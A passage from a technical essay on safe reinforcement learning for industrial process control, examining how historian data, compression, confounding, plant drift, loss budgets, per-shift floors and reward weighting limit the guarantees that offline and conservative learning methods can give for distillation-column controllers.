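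The importance-sampling method's best setting was δ at 90 per cent, which makes the main safety margin in Thomas and colleagues' capped formula less than half as large as it is at 5 per cent. But at that setting the guarantee can be false nine times in ten. SPIBB did well with hand-picked thresholds of 10 or 20 visits, at least 400,000 times fewer than the 8.2 million above.

### An incumbent that never varies

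Suppose the incumbent is a PID loop with fixed settings, and a proposed policy copies it with probability 0.9 at each decision and otherwise opens the valve further. Every recorded action is the incumbent's, so if a batch has 20 decisions, importance sampling gives each recorded batch a weight of 0.9 to the power 20, or 0.12. The estimated return is therefore 12 per cent of the incumbent's, whether opening the valve further would double the profit or flood the column.

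SPIBB can't improve on the incumbent with this data either. An action that the incumbent never takes has no records, so SPIBB keeps its probability at zero and returns the incumbent unchanged. The theorem would still allow this policy a large loss, although it is identical to the incumbent and can't perform any worse.

Dividing measurements into bands can make a fixed controller appear to take different actions in the same state. Suppose one band runs from 70 to 75 °C, and the controller opens the steam valve to 44 per cent at 70 °C and 40 per cent at 75 °C. The records then contain several valve openings for one state, but the larger openings always occurred at lower temperatures. An algorithm that compares these openings would attribute the effect of the starting temperature to the valve.

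A neural network will estimate a value even for an action that does not appear in the data. *HOFLON* (2025) describes valuing such actions accurately as the key challenge of offline reinforcement learning.

Data from start-ups and grade changes, in which a plant switches from one product specification to another, is more varied because historians hold many runs by different operators or under different controller tunings. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) reports that the HOFLON method beat the best historical runs on a reactor start-up and a paper-machine grade change. This is encouraging for transitions, but a column that runs steadily for months under the same feedback loops provides far less variety.

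### Two plants with identical records

Even when a valve moves constantly, the records may not reveal what it does. Let $y$ be a temperature's deviation from its target and $u$ the valve's deviation from its usual position. A simple model of the next minute is

$$y_{t+1}=a\,y_t+b\,u_t+\text{noise}$$

Here $a$ is the share of a deviation that remains after a minute if the valve doesn't move, and $b$ is the effect of the valve. Suppose the incumbent sets $u=-0.8y$. Substituting this into the model gives

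$$y_{t+1}=(a-0.8b)\,y_t+\text{noise}$$

The coefficient in brackets is 0.5 both for $a=0.9$, $b=0.5$ and for $a=1.3$, $b=1.0$, so the two pairs fit the records equally well, however long the records are.

Suppose an engineer wants to reduce wear on the valve by lowering the gain from 0.8 to 0.2. In the plant with $a=0.9$, the coefficient rises to 0.8, so deviations fade more slowly. In the plant with $a=1.3$, it rises to 1.1, and a deviation of one degree grows to almost ten degrees in 24 minutes. Any set of plausible models has to include both plants, so the new gain fails a worst-case comparison.

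Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give the general version. In this example, anyone can add an amount Δ to $b$ and 0.8Δ to $a$ without changing the fit. Knowing the controller's gain doesn't help. Shardt and Huang, in *Data Quality Assessment for System Identification*, reach the same conclusion through least squares, the usual way of fitting such a model. Because every $u$ is −0.8 times the matching $y$, the calculation has to invert the matrix

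$$\begin{pmatrix}\sum y^2 & -0.8\sum y^2\\ -0.8\sum y^2 & 0.64\sum y^2\end{pmatrix}$$

whose determinant is zero, so there is no unique solution. They describe closed-loop data without setpoint changes as the most common type that industry collects.

A delay can remove the problem. If the valve takes an extra minute to act, the next temperature depends on the current temperature and the *previous* valve position, which are no longer proportional. A more complex controller can have the same effect. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derive exact conditions for a single loop with fixed linear feedback and no outside signal. But Gustavsson and colleagues warn that checking such conditions requires knowing how complex the true plant is, which the closed-loop data can't confirm afterwards.

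Shardt and Huang also tried routine data from a heated tank with a 40-second delay and a constant temperature setpoint. They measured data quality with an index of how close the matrix comes to having no inverse, for which 10,000 is a common upper limit. Their four stretches of data scored between 2 and 29, and they judged the fitted models close to the results of separate step tests. But the printed coefficients imply time constants 1.5 to 2.7 times as long as in the step tests, and steam effects 0.2 to 1.4 times as large. In two of the four stretches, the time constant differs from the step-test value by more than two standard errors. Data can therefore pass a test for invertibility and still give a poor model.

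### Longer horizons and faster sampling

With one decision a minute, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about 20 minutes. A column with a time constant of 12 hours needs a horizon at least 36 times as long. The required number of visits grows with the square of the horizon, so it rises by a factor of about 1,300, which increases the 15.6 years to about 20,000 years.

Faster sampling makes the data requirement harder to meet. ISA (2016), the automation engineers' society, describes how plants moved from storing a reading every one to five minutes to collecting data at subsecond intervals. Suppose a plant goes from one reading a minute to one a second, and its controller decides equally often. The plant collects readings 60 times as fast, but 20 minutes is now 1,200 steps instead of 20, so the number of readings required rises by a factor of 3,600. Collecting enough data would therefore take 60 times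 as long, which is more than 900 years for one combination.

For importance sampling, Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the data requirement grows exponentially with the horizon. Suppose the incumbent's valve position varies randomly with standard deviation σ, and a new policy shifts its average by $d$. Over $T$ independent decisions, the average squared weight is

$$e^{\,T d^2/\sigma^2}$$

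With 480 decisions a day and a shift of one tenth of σ, this factor is 122, so a year of daily records contains about as much information as three days of running the new policy directly. With a shift of one fifth of σ, the factor is 220 million, and the same records contain almost no information about the new policy.

### What compression removes

Many historians compress readings before storing them. GE's *Evaluate and Control Data Compression* advises users against storing "redundant or non-varying data values". *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses* (Thornhill, Shoukat Choudhury and Shah, 2004) studies a widely used method called *swinging door* compression. This method starts from the last stored reading and skips later ones while they stay close enough to a straight trend. When a reading strays too far, the method stores the last one that fitted and starts again.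 Software then rebuilds the record by joining the stored readings with straight lines.

These lines can make an effect appear to start before its cause. Suppose the tolerance is 1 °C. The temperature stays at 70 °C for eight minutes, then an operator opens the steam valve. The temperature is 71.5 °C at minutes 9 and 10, then 73 °C at minute 11. The method stores the readings from minutes 0 and 10. In the rebuilt record, the temperature climbs steadily from minute 0, eight minutes before the valve moved.

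Thornhill and colleagues examined an industrial data set with 21 measurements and about 1,500 readings of each. The *compression factor*, the number of original readings per stored one, was as high as 93.8, which leaves about 16 real readings out of 1,500. An algorithm that counts visits would count all 1,500. Thornhill and colleagues consider compressed data usable, with caution, up to a factor of 3, and only five of the 21 measurements were within that limit.

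In one comparison, three flow signals that had been compressed and rebuilt had different averages and lower variance than the originals, and they looked more predictable. Confidence intervals calculated from such data could be too narrow, so compression can turn a guarantee too loose to be useful into one that looks useful but is false.

Engineers can't recover the lost readings, but they can detect the compression. The change between consecutive readings is constant along a straight segment, so a different change marks where the segment ends. By this method, one measurement in the industrial data set had only 36 straight segments across 1,500 readings, a compression factor of about 42.

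### Reasons that operators don't record

Plant historians usually log what operators do. ABB's *Workflow mining of operator audit trails* lists setpoint changes, valve movements, start-ups and shutdowns among the logged events. But the log may not record the reason for an action, which might be a phone call from the tank farm.

Suppose half of a column's shifts have light feed and half have heavy feed. The operators know which is coming, but the historian doesn't record it. The operators use high steam in 90 per cent of heavy-feed shifts and 10 per cent of light-feed shifts.

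| Earnings per shift | Low steam | High steam |
|---|---|---|
| Light feed | 110 | 105 |
| Heavy feed | 80 | 90 |
| Average in the records | 107 | 91.5 |
| True average if used in every shift | 95 | 97.5 |

In the records, low steam earns 15.5 more than high steam because operators mostly used low steam when the feed was good. A controller that always used low steam would earn 95, compared with 99.25 for the operators.

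Neither importance sampling nor SPIBB would detect this error. Each setting appears in half of the shifts, so both settings have plenty of records and the importance weights are moderate. After 1,000 shifts, the estimate of 107 would have a standard error of only 0.4, and more data would narrow the confidence bound without correcting the estimate.

### A plant that changes while the records grow

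The visit threshold assumes that the plant stays the same. If operators clean a heat exchanger every six months, one run between cleanings gives about 263,000 one-minute readings. Collecting 8.2 million would take 31 such runs, and the plant would have to behave the same way in each.

When a plant drifts, adding older records eventually makes estimates less accurate. Suppose the effect of a valve drifts by 1 per cent a month, and one month of data estimates it with a standard error of 3 per cent. Averaging over more months reduces the random error but increases the error from drift. Counting 1.645 standard errors plus the error from drift, the total is 5.4 per cent with one month of data, 4.3 per cent with three, and more with any longer period. Without drift, five years of data would reduce it to 0.6 per cent. The benefit of a new controller is often only a few per cent, so an error of 4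 per cent could easily hide it.

Shardt and Huang recommend splitting the records into stretches with constant behaviour before fitting a model, because a mixture of several behaviours can look more informative than it is. In the heated-tank experiment, their method ended each stretch within about a minute of the actual change. Those changes were abrupt because the experimenters turned a valve or moved the level setpoint. Fouling builds up gradually, so there is no clear point at which to split the records.

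### Small tests and what they cost

Engineers can distinguish the two plants with identical records by moving the valve for reasons unrelated to the temperature, for example by adding small random movements or changing the setpoint. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) shows in a simple example that, if the controller's gain is known, variation in either the setpoint or an outside disturbance makes the plant's parameters identifiable.

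Engineers can also alternate between two controllers. With a gain of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the temperature coefficient becomes 0.6 in one plant and 0.7 in the other, so the two plants produce different records. Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström prove in *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control* that switching between enough linear controllers always makes a linear plant as identifiable as it would be without feedback. A plant with one valve and one measurement needs two controllers.

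The table compares what these tests require to estimate $b$ with a standard error of 0.125, a quarter of the difference between the two candidate values. The calculations use $a=0.9$, $b=0.5$ and independent noise of 1 °C per minute.

| Source of information | Time needed | Increase in temperature variance |
|---|---|---|
| Random valve movements, standard deviation 0.1% of travel | 4.4 days | 0.25% |
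| Random valve movements, standard deviation 0.2% of travel | 27 hours | 1% |
| Setpoint held alternately 0.5 °C above and below target | 7.5 hours | 12% |
| Alternating gains of 0.8 and 0.6 | 3.1 days | 9% |
| Value of $a$ known from physics | 75 minutes | None |

Doubling the random movements cuts the time to a quarter and quadruples the added variance, so the total disturbance stays the same. The slower version might suit a plant with little room for off-specification product, as long as conditions stay constant for four days.

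Gustavsson and colleagues found that feedback doesn't necessarily make such tests less accurate. For a simple plant with a limit on output variance, the best experiment uses the tightest possible control and adds a random signal until the variance reaches the limit. They acknowledge that designing the tightest control requires the model that the test is supposed to provide.

Companies already run larger tests of this kind when they install MPC. *Machine Learning Techniques for Model Identification from Historical Data for Control* (2018) calls data collection the most time-consuming step of an installation. *Hierarchical Multilabel Segmentation for System Identification Using Historical Data* (Manikandan and Rengaswamy, 2019) adds that step tests may not be economical, and suggests using informative stretches scattered through the historian instead. Past setpoint changes and retunings can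 serve as experiments without new tests, but engineers often retune a loop because the plant has changed, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the retuning from the effect of the plant change.

Test signals help much less with methods that count visits. Suppose a plant spends equal time in each of its 25 states and deliberately takes each of three alternative actions 1 per cent of the time. At one decision a minute, collecting 100 records of each alternative in every state would take 174 days. That is enough for a threshold chosen by hand, but collecting 8.2 million of each would take 39,000 years.

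### What known physics can replace

The 75 minutes in the last row of the table show how much physical knowledge can help. If a heat balance gives $a=0.9$ and the records give a coefficient of 0.5, then $b$ must be 0.5, and no test is needed. But if the heat balance is wrong and $a$ is really 0.95, the estimate of $b$ is off by 0.06, and routine data can't reveal the error.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) adds this kind of knowledge to SPIBB. If engineers know that several combinations of state and action share the same probabilities, the algorithm pools the records for those combinations, even if the probabilities are unknown. For example, a valve might stick equally often at every feed rate. If all 100 combinations in the earlier calculation shared their probabilities, the plant would need 15.6 years of records instead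 of 1,560.

Their method can also remove actions before it looks at any data. It calculates the best and worst returns each action could have under any values of the unknown probabilities, and discards an action if its best return is lower than another action's worst. On five benchmark problems, these techniques reduced the amount of data needed by several orders of magnitude. None of the benchmarks was a chemical plant, and the guarantee fails if engineers pool data from conditions that differ, such as a clean and a fouled heat exchanger.

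### Staying close to the incumbent

Small changes need less evidence. In the two-plant example, the records show only that $a=0.5+0.8b$. Lowering the gain from 0.8 to 0.2 is safe only if $b$ is below 0.83. Lowering it to 0.7 is safe for any $b$ below 5, and an engineer might be able to confirm that bound from the valve's size. Running the plant at 0.7 also provides the data from a second controller needed to estimate $b$, and that estimate can be used to judge the next change.

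*One-step methods* apply similar caution to learned policies by estimating the value of the historical behaviour and improving on it only once, which avoids building further estimates on untried actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* combines this approach with a Gaussian process and tests uncertainty penalties of several strengths. A stronger penalty keeps the controller closer to the recorded actions, where the estimates are more reliable but there may be less room for improvement.

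A cautious controller can still do worse than the operators if the worse setting looks better in the records. In the steam example, a controller that follows the operators in 90 per cent of shifts and uses low steam in the rest would lose about 0.4 per shift, even though the records predict a gain. To detect this error, the plant could choose the steam setting by coin toss in a random tenth of its shifts, which would cost about 0.3 per cent of earnings. A year would provide about 110 such shifts, and the estimated advantage of high steam would be around 2.5, with a standard error of 2.3. This is too imprecise to show which setting is better, but it would rule out the advantage of 15.5 for low steam estimated from the records.

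## Does a cumulative loss budget prevent an unacceptable shift?

A cumulative loss budget doesn't prevent an unacceptable shift. The floor in conservative bandits applies to the running total, so a learner can have a terrible shift if enough good ones came first. Suppose a normal shift is worth 1 and the tolerance α is 5 per cent. After 60 normal shifts, the plant has earned 60. The floor after 63 shifts is 0.95 × 63 = 59.85, so the learner may produce nothing for three shifts in a row. It may instead have one shift that loses twice what a normal shift earns, because the remaining 58 is still above the 61-shift floor of 57.95.

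The protection weakens as the learner accumulates gains. Suppose the learner must stay within 5 per cent of the incumbent's total earnings, and it earns 3 per cent more than the incumbent for 300 shifts. Its total is then 309 times what the incumbent earns per shift. It may produce nothing for the next 25 shifts, or more than eight days at three shifts a day, because the floor after 325 shifts is 308.75. Earnings over the latest 90 shifts would be 26 per cent below normal, while the running total would still be within 5 per cent. Kazerouni and colleagues describe a large α as a manager's willingness to take risk, but α limits only the total loss, and a manager who would accept that loss over a year might not accept it within a week.

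The floor permits such a run of bad shifts, but an algorithm won't necessarily produce one. Conservative UCB tries untested settings as soon as the floor allows, and if results vary little from shift to shift, it drops a worthless setting after one trial. With a fixed list of settings, the worst case is about one lost shift in every 20. A cluster of lost shifts requires a large budget and something new to learn about, such as an unfamiliar feed or a valve that engineers have just put under the learner's control.

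### What operators do when they lose trust

A learner can recover a loss only while it is running. If it loses three shifts' production and then produces 3 per cent more than the incumbent, it needs 100 shifts, or about 33 days, to recover the loss. If operators switch it off after the third bad shift, the loss is permanent, even though the guarantee still holds.

There is little evidence on how people react to a single bad shift, and most of it concerns distrust in general. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes training for operators of air separation plants that run under MPC. One exercise randomly puts a simulated controller into one of ten modes, nine of which lead it to make wrong decisions. Trainees have to decide whether to keep trusting it or take control. In the example given, they should act before large fluctuations set off the plant's alarms. An operator with this training would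 probably take control without waiting to see whether the running total stayed above a floor.

According to the review *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), operators used to single control loops can find advanced process control hard to follow, and may disable it when they don't understand or trust its actions. The review also describes operators who lost trust in a model after frequently noticing that its predictions didn't match actual battery conditions. Those operators were reacting to repeated errors, and operators may react differently to a single error.

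The car manufacturing control system in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) normally penalises policies that change setpoints too much, because operators distrust such policies. In a six-month evaluation at one facility, engineers turned this penalty off. Operators then overrode 23 per cent of the deployed policies, although all of them had met the thresholds for accuracy and product quality. Meeting a numerical standard therefore did not guarantee that operators would keep a policy running, but the result doesn't show how they respond to lost production.

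Time in service is a poor substitute for direct evidence because operators can leave a controller on while narrowing its limits, as they did at the Sines refinery. A plant could learn more by using its historian data to compare how often operators switch a controller off in the day after a poor shift with how often they do so on other days. But an upset that the controller didn't cause could still explain both the poor shift and the switch-off.

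### The case for counting only the total

A defender of the running total could reply that the company's accounts record total loss, so three lost shifts cost the same margin whether they happen in one day or over three months.

The incumbent has bad shifts too. If equipment failures stop all production in one of its shifts per 100 on average, it has a 45 per cent chance of at least one such shift in 60. If every shift had to produce something, the incumbent would therefore fail in nearly half of all 60-shift periods.

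This argument works as long as losses add up, but often they don't. A tank that holds one shift's product can cover one lost shift without the plant missing a delivery, but not three in a row. Engineers could subtract the cost of missed deliveries from the reward, but some shifts might then have a negative average value, which Wu and colleagues' method doesn't allow. The incumbent's bad shifts are a fair standard for the learner, provided the comparison covers how often they occur and how long they last.

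### A floor for every shift

Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, apply the floor to each round separately. With the same 5 per cent tolerance, the requirement is

$$\mu_{I_t}\ge(1-\alpha)\mu_0\qquad\text{for every round } t$$

Good shifts no longer build up credit for bad ones. A learner that meets this floor in every round also meets the running-total floor.

If the learner can't use results from one setting to predict another's, the new rule forbids every first trial, because an untested setting might earn nothing. Khezeli and Bitar therefore assume that reward is a weighted sum of a setting's features, and that the learner can blend settings. Suppose the incumbent uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour and earns 1 per shift, while an untested setting of 14 tonnes might earn nothing. A blend of 95 per cent of the old setting and 5 per cent of the new one uses 10.2 tonnes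 and earns at least 0.95. Blending doesn't work for a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to run a pump.

Blending slows learning. A 5 per cent blend produces only 5 per cent of the new setting's effect, so it takes 400 blended shifts to learn as much as from one full trial. Suppose the new setting would earn 1.03, results vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner sets its lower limit two standard errors below its estimate. The learner would need about 2,500 blended shifts, or more than two years, to show that the full setting earns at least 0.95. Under the running-total rule, it could try the full setting after 19 incumbent shifts. A learner that increased the share of the new setting as its lower limit rose could reach the full setting in about 80 shifts.

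Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, prove that the number of cautious rounds grows only with the logarithm of the run's length, whereas Khezeli and Bitar's limit grows with the square root. However, Moradipari and colleagues' limit can grow with $1/\alpha^4$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance can raise the limit by a factor of 16. Smaller blends account for a factor of four, and the extra precision needed to show that an action is within the narrower tolerance accounts for the other four. If the incumbent's earnings are unknown, the limit rises by a further factor of $(2-\alpha)^2$, or about 3.8 at a 5 per cent tolerance.

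In 250 simulations by Khezeli and Bitar, with a floor at 80 per cent of the baseline's reward, their algorithm stayed above the floor in every round. Kazerouni and colleagues' CLUCB, which protects only the running total, fell below the floor early on. Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm had higher regret than CLUCB at first, but its regret grew more slowly later. In a simulation by Moradipari and colleagues, the baseline's reward was 0.5 and the floor was 0.4. The learner's reward was about 0.475 in the early rounds and never fell below the floor in 3,000 rounds. A plant using such a method would have a long series of slightly worse shifts while the controller learned.

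Even this floor covers only expected reward. If reward per shift has a standard deviation of 0.1, an incumbent that averages 1 earns less than 0.85 in about 7 per cent of shifts, while a learner that averages 0.95 does so in 16 per cent. Over 60 shifts, that means nine or ten such shifts instead of four.

### A floor for every episode

Li and colleagues set a floor for the expected total reward of each episode, which could be an eight-hour shift with a decision every three minutes, or 160 in all. Their algorithm, StepMix, can't use surplus reward from earlier episodes to make up for a shortfall. It lets the incumbent run the first part of an episode and the learner run the rest. For each possible handover time, it calculates a pessimistic estimate of the episode's total reward, then picks the earliest handover that keeps this estimate above the floor. It uses up any remaining margin by sometimes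 handing over one step earlier.

For example, suppose each step is an hour and the floor is 0.95. The pessimistic total is 0.96 if the learner runs the last hour and 0.92 if it runs the last two. The learner then always runs the last hour, and its probability of choosing the action in the hour before is

$$\frac{0.96-0.95}{0.96-0.92}=25\%$$

This works for batches that start afresh. In a continuous column, the learner would experiment at the end of the shift, and the consequences would carry over into the next one.

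A simpler version, EpsMix, randomly selects either the incumbent or the learner's policy at the start of each episode. It meets the floor only on average over that random selection. If the learner's policy produces nothing, running it with a probability of 5 per cent still satisfies a floor of 0.95. In 60 shifts, the plant would lose three on average and have a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one. EpsMix therefore gives managers little more protection against a bad shift than the running total does.

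The stricter floor also increases the bound on regret. Let $\Delta_0$ be the best policy's advantage over the incumbent and $\kappa$ the permitted loss per episode. The leading part of the extra regret is $1+\Delta_0/\kappa$ times as large as with a running total. If the best policy is 3 per cent better than the incumbent, this factor is 1.6 when $\kappa$ is 5 per cent and 4 when $\kappa$ is 1 per cent. The full theorem adds a term that grows with the square of the number of states.

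Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on a random problem with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. Neither algorithm fell below the floor in ten trials, and stricter floors delayed improvement. When the algorithms had to learn the baseline policy from records, Li and colleagues gave them 5,000 or 8,000 logged episodes. At one episode per shift, collecting 5,000 would take about four and a half years, and collecting 8,000 would take about seven.

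### An allowance for departing from the incumbent

The data-centre method of Yang and colleagues limits the learner's loss relative to the old controller's by giving the learner an allowance for departing from the old controller's actions. Departures use up the allowance, which grows by at least a fixed amount at each step. If the learner proposes an action that would exceed the allowance, the algorithm substitutes the nearest permitted action.

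Unused allowance carries over within an episode, so a longer episode allows a larger loss in a single shift. If each shift is an episode and the tolerance is worth 5 per cent of a shift, the plant can lose no more than that in any shift. If the whole run is one episode, a learner that follows the incumbent for 60 shifts can build up enough allowance to lose the next three entirely.

More data can't recover the performance lost to this protection. Suppose the best valve position is 10 per cent of the valve's travel away from the incumbent's, and the allowance permits a move of only 4 per cent. The learner stays 6 per cent short of the best position however long it runs. Yang and colleagues' regret bound therefore includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. In their simulations of scheduling computing work, the method never exceeded its cost limit, while ordinary and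 constrained reinforcement learning sometimes did.

### Checkpoints and restarts

Garcelon and colleagues consider a looser rule for managers who check performance only every few days. The running total has to be above the floor only at scheduled checkpoints. Before each action, the algorithm assumes the incumbent will run from the next round until the next checkpoint, and counts the budget those rounds would add. With a checkpoint every 90 shifts, the learner could lose four shifts after 60 normal ones. The incumbent would then run for the remaining 26 shifts and bring the total to 86, just above the floor of 85.5.

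In the simulations, longer intervals between checkpoints brought regret closer to that of ordinary UCB. If managers might check at any time, the algorithm has to meet the floor in every round.

A plant could also make the rule stricter by resetting the recorded totals to zero every 90 shifts, while keeping everything the learner had learned. After 300 shifts at 3 per cent above the incumbent, the learner would be 30 shifts into a new period, with a total of 30.9. It could lose two shifts in a row instead of the 25 allowed without the reset. The reset restricts the learner little once it has found a setting that is reliably better than the floor, because running that setting rebuilds the budget. A learner that was still experimenting would have to go back to the incumbent more often. Garcelon and colleagues warn that in a plant with tanks or slow recovery, even running the incumbent may not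 rebuild the budget immediately.

### Counting the money received

Du and colleagues apply the running-total floor to realised reward. Their algorithm meets it with certainty by using the same zero-reward test as Wu and colleagues' adversarial version. The extra regret doesn't grow with the length of the run. But good shifts still build up credit, so the learner can lose three shifts after 60 normal ones. The model requires all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover a shift that loses money.

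The certainty also depends on the incumbent earning a known, constant reward. If a real incumbent earns 0.90 in its first shift, the total is below a floor of 0.95 before the learner has acted.

Du and colleagues also analyse a version that scores each action on the mean and variance of its reward. The variance penalty discourages erratic settings, but it penalises a setting for unusually good shifts as well as bad ones.

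### A limit on the worst shifts

A plant could instead limit the average of its worst shifts, a measure called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses CVaR as a constraint. If an incumbent's results follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its worst 5 per cent of shifts average about 0.79. Suppose managers require the worst three of the learner's latest 60 shifts, also 5 per cent, to average at least 0.75. One lost shift and two shifts at 1 average 0.67, which breaks the limit. One shift at 0.25 and two at 1 just meet it.

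The period over which the limit applies also matters. In a record of about 300 shifts, the worst 5 per cent are 15 shifts. The learner could lose four of them and still meet the limit if the other shifts earned 1.03 each. The paper's constraint covers the discounted total cost of a whole run, so engineers would have to treat each shift as a separate run to limit the worst shifts.

Such limits need a lot of data because most shifts provide little information about the worst ones. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the effective sample size as the chosen share times the number of samples. For the worst 5 per cent of 60 shifts, the effective sample size is three. A plant would need 1,200 shifts, more than a year's worth, to raise it to 60. A limit that managers calculate from past results also can't prevent the first disaster.

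### The same 60 shifts under each rule

The table uses a 5 per cent tolerance, except in the last row. A lost shift is one that produces nothing.

| Rule | Lost shifts in a row allowed after 60 normal shifts | Lowest value allowed for the next shift | Lost shifts in a row allowed after 300 shifts at 1.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 3 | −2.05 | 25 |
| Running total of realised reward | 3 | 0 (the model excludes losses) | 25 |
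| Running total, checked every 90 shifts | 4 | −3.5 | 27 |
| Running total, restarted every 90 shifts | 3 | −2.05 | 2 |
| Floor for every shift | None | 0.95 in expectation | None |
| StepMix, one shift per episode | None | 0.95 in expectation | None |
| EpsMix, one shift per episode | No fixed limit; 5% chance per shift | 0, with 5% probability | No fixed limit |
| Allowance for departures, one shift per episode | None | 0.95 in normal conditions | None |
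| Worst 5% of the latest 60 shifts must average 0.75 | None | 0.25 | None |

A plant can also combine two rules with different tolerances, such as 5 per cent for the running total and 20 per cent for any single shift. In the steam example, the looser shift floor would let the learner use blends of 20 per cent. It would need about 19 blended shifts, instead of 2,500, before running the new setting in full, plus about six incumbent shifts to satisfy the running total. No shift would have an expected value below 0.80, as long as reward changes in proportion to steam. That assumption fails if the column floods somewhere between 10 and 14 tonnes an hour, in which case a small increase in steam could still ruin a whole shift.

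## Can one reward number stand for everything a plant is judged on?

Every floor described so far applies to one number, the reward, but people at a plant judge a controller on many things. Lademann and colleagues use five criteria for their heating network, including wear and carbon dioxide emissions. In Costa and colleagues' grinding trial, throughput rose but product size became more variable. On the ENEOS tower, product quality, recovered heat and the operators' workload all mattered. The checklist in *Advanced Control Unleashed*, a book on plant performance, covers oscillating loops, upsets, sticking valves and loops that don't run in their highest automatic mode.

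A trial on a distillation column might track throughput, yield, energy, off-specification product, emissions, limit violations, valve wear, alarms and operator workload. Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a single number, so engineers multiply each quantity by a weight and add the results.

### A better total with twice the bad product

Suppose a plant earns $100 on each tonne of on-specification product before paying for steam, which costs $50 a tonne. The plant sells off-specification product at cost, so it doesn't earn the $100 on those tonnes.

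| Per day | Weight per tonne | Incumbent | New controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product made | +$100 | 500 t | 510 t |
| Steam used | −$50 | 190 t | 184 t |
| Off-specification product | −$100 | 5 t | 10 t |
| **Reward** | | **$40,000** | **$40,800** |

The new controller raises the reward by 2 per cent but doubles the off-specification product, and a guarantee on the reward still holds throughout. With α = 5 per cent, the floor rises by $38,000 a day, so each day under the new controller adds $2,800 to the loss budget. A certificate of "no worse than the baseline" would also be true, because the reward is higher. At the same production and steam use, the new controller could make 38 tonnes of off-specification product a day and still meet the 5 per cent floor.

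If reprocessing each bad tonne costs the plant another $300, the correct weight is $400. The incumbent then earns $38,500 and the new controller $37,800, which is 1.8 per cent less. The new controller earns less than the incumbent at any weight above $260 a tonne, and above about $630 it earns over 5 per cent less, which violates the 5 per cent floor.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) argues that adding up objectives requires setting uncertain trade-offs in advance, and moves that decision from the people affected to the system's developer. Here, the person who enters $100 or $400 chooses the winner, perhaps without knowing it.

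### Limits outside the reward

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps some quantities out of the reward and gives each one its own limit. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) writes the problem as

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_k(\pi)\le V_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

$R$ is the policy's total reward, $C_k$ is its total for the $k$th cost, and $V_k$ is the limit on that cost. If engineers limit off-specification product to an average of 5 tonnes a day, the new controller fails because it exceeds that limit, however much extra throughput it delivers.

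The best policy under such a limit may have to mix two ways of running the plant. Suppose a fast mode earns $43,000 a day with 12 tonnes of bad product, and a normal mode earns $40,000 with 2 tonnes. Running the fast mode on 30 per cent of days gives exactly 5 tonnes a day on average. No weight makes this mixture score higher than every other mixture. The weighted sum is highest with the fast mode every day if the weight is below $300 a tonne, and with the normal mode every day if it is above $300. At exactly $300, every mixture scores the same, including one that makes 12 tonnes a day.

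*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues against a single reward because a constrained goal may have only random policies as its best solutions, whereas maximising an expected reward never requires randomness. A plant could get the same average without choosing at random by scheduling the fast mode on three days in ten. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also shows that constrained goals can violate two of the axioms that allow a single reward to represent a set of preferences.

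The formula does not check whether an untried policy meets its limits, so someone still has to show that it does. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with an algorithm that runs a policy only if its predicted cost stays below the limit, with a safety margin, in each of several plausible models of the system. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the policies meet the limit in every episode with high probability, and that learning stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can safely reach.

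Plant records may contain little evidence about the limits that matter most. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* notes that safety violations are likely to be very rare in a system's logs, and that operators often take safety limits for granted and don't specify them.

### No loss on any objective

A manager may not know what limit to set for valve movements or steam use, but the historian shows what the incumbent achieved. Satija, Pineau and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, use the baseline's performance as the limit for every objective. Their condition is

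$$\Pr\big(J_k(\pi_{\text{new}})-J_k(\pi_b)>-\zeta\ \text{ for every } k\ \big|\ \text{data}\big)>1-\delta$$

where $J_k$ is the expected return for objective $k$. The user still supplies weights, but they only determine which of the acceptable policies the algorithm prefers. A bad weight can waste an opportunity, but it can't justify a loss on one objective by a gain on another.

In each state, the algorithm chooses the action probabilities with the highest weighted value, subject to two tests. One is the budget from the soft version of SPIBB, which limits changes to actions with few records. The other requires

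$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,\hat A_k(s,a)\ge 0\qquad\text{for every } k$$

$\hat A_k$ is the estimated advantage of an action over following the baseline for objective $k$. Suppose more steam improves throughput by 3 and worsens quality by 1, while more reflux (returning condensed product to the column) worsens throughput by 1 and improves quality by 1. Shifting probability to steam alone fails the test because quality worsens, but shifting equal amounts to both actions passes because throughput improves and quality stays level.

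Satija and colleagues prove that no objective loses more than $\epsilon v_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where ε is the budget for changes and $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, both of which appear in their experiments, the bound is ten times the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. The proof also relies on the soft version of SPIBB, in which Scholl and colleagues found a gap. Scholl's repair evaluates actions using recorded returns, but Satija's algorithm uses an estimated model, so the repaired proof doesn't cover it as it stands.

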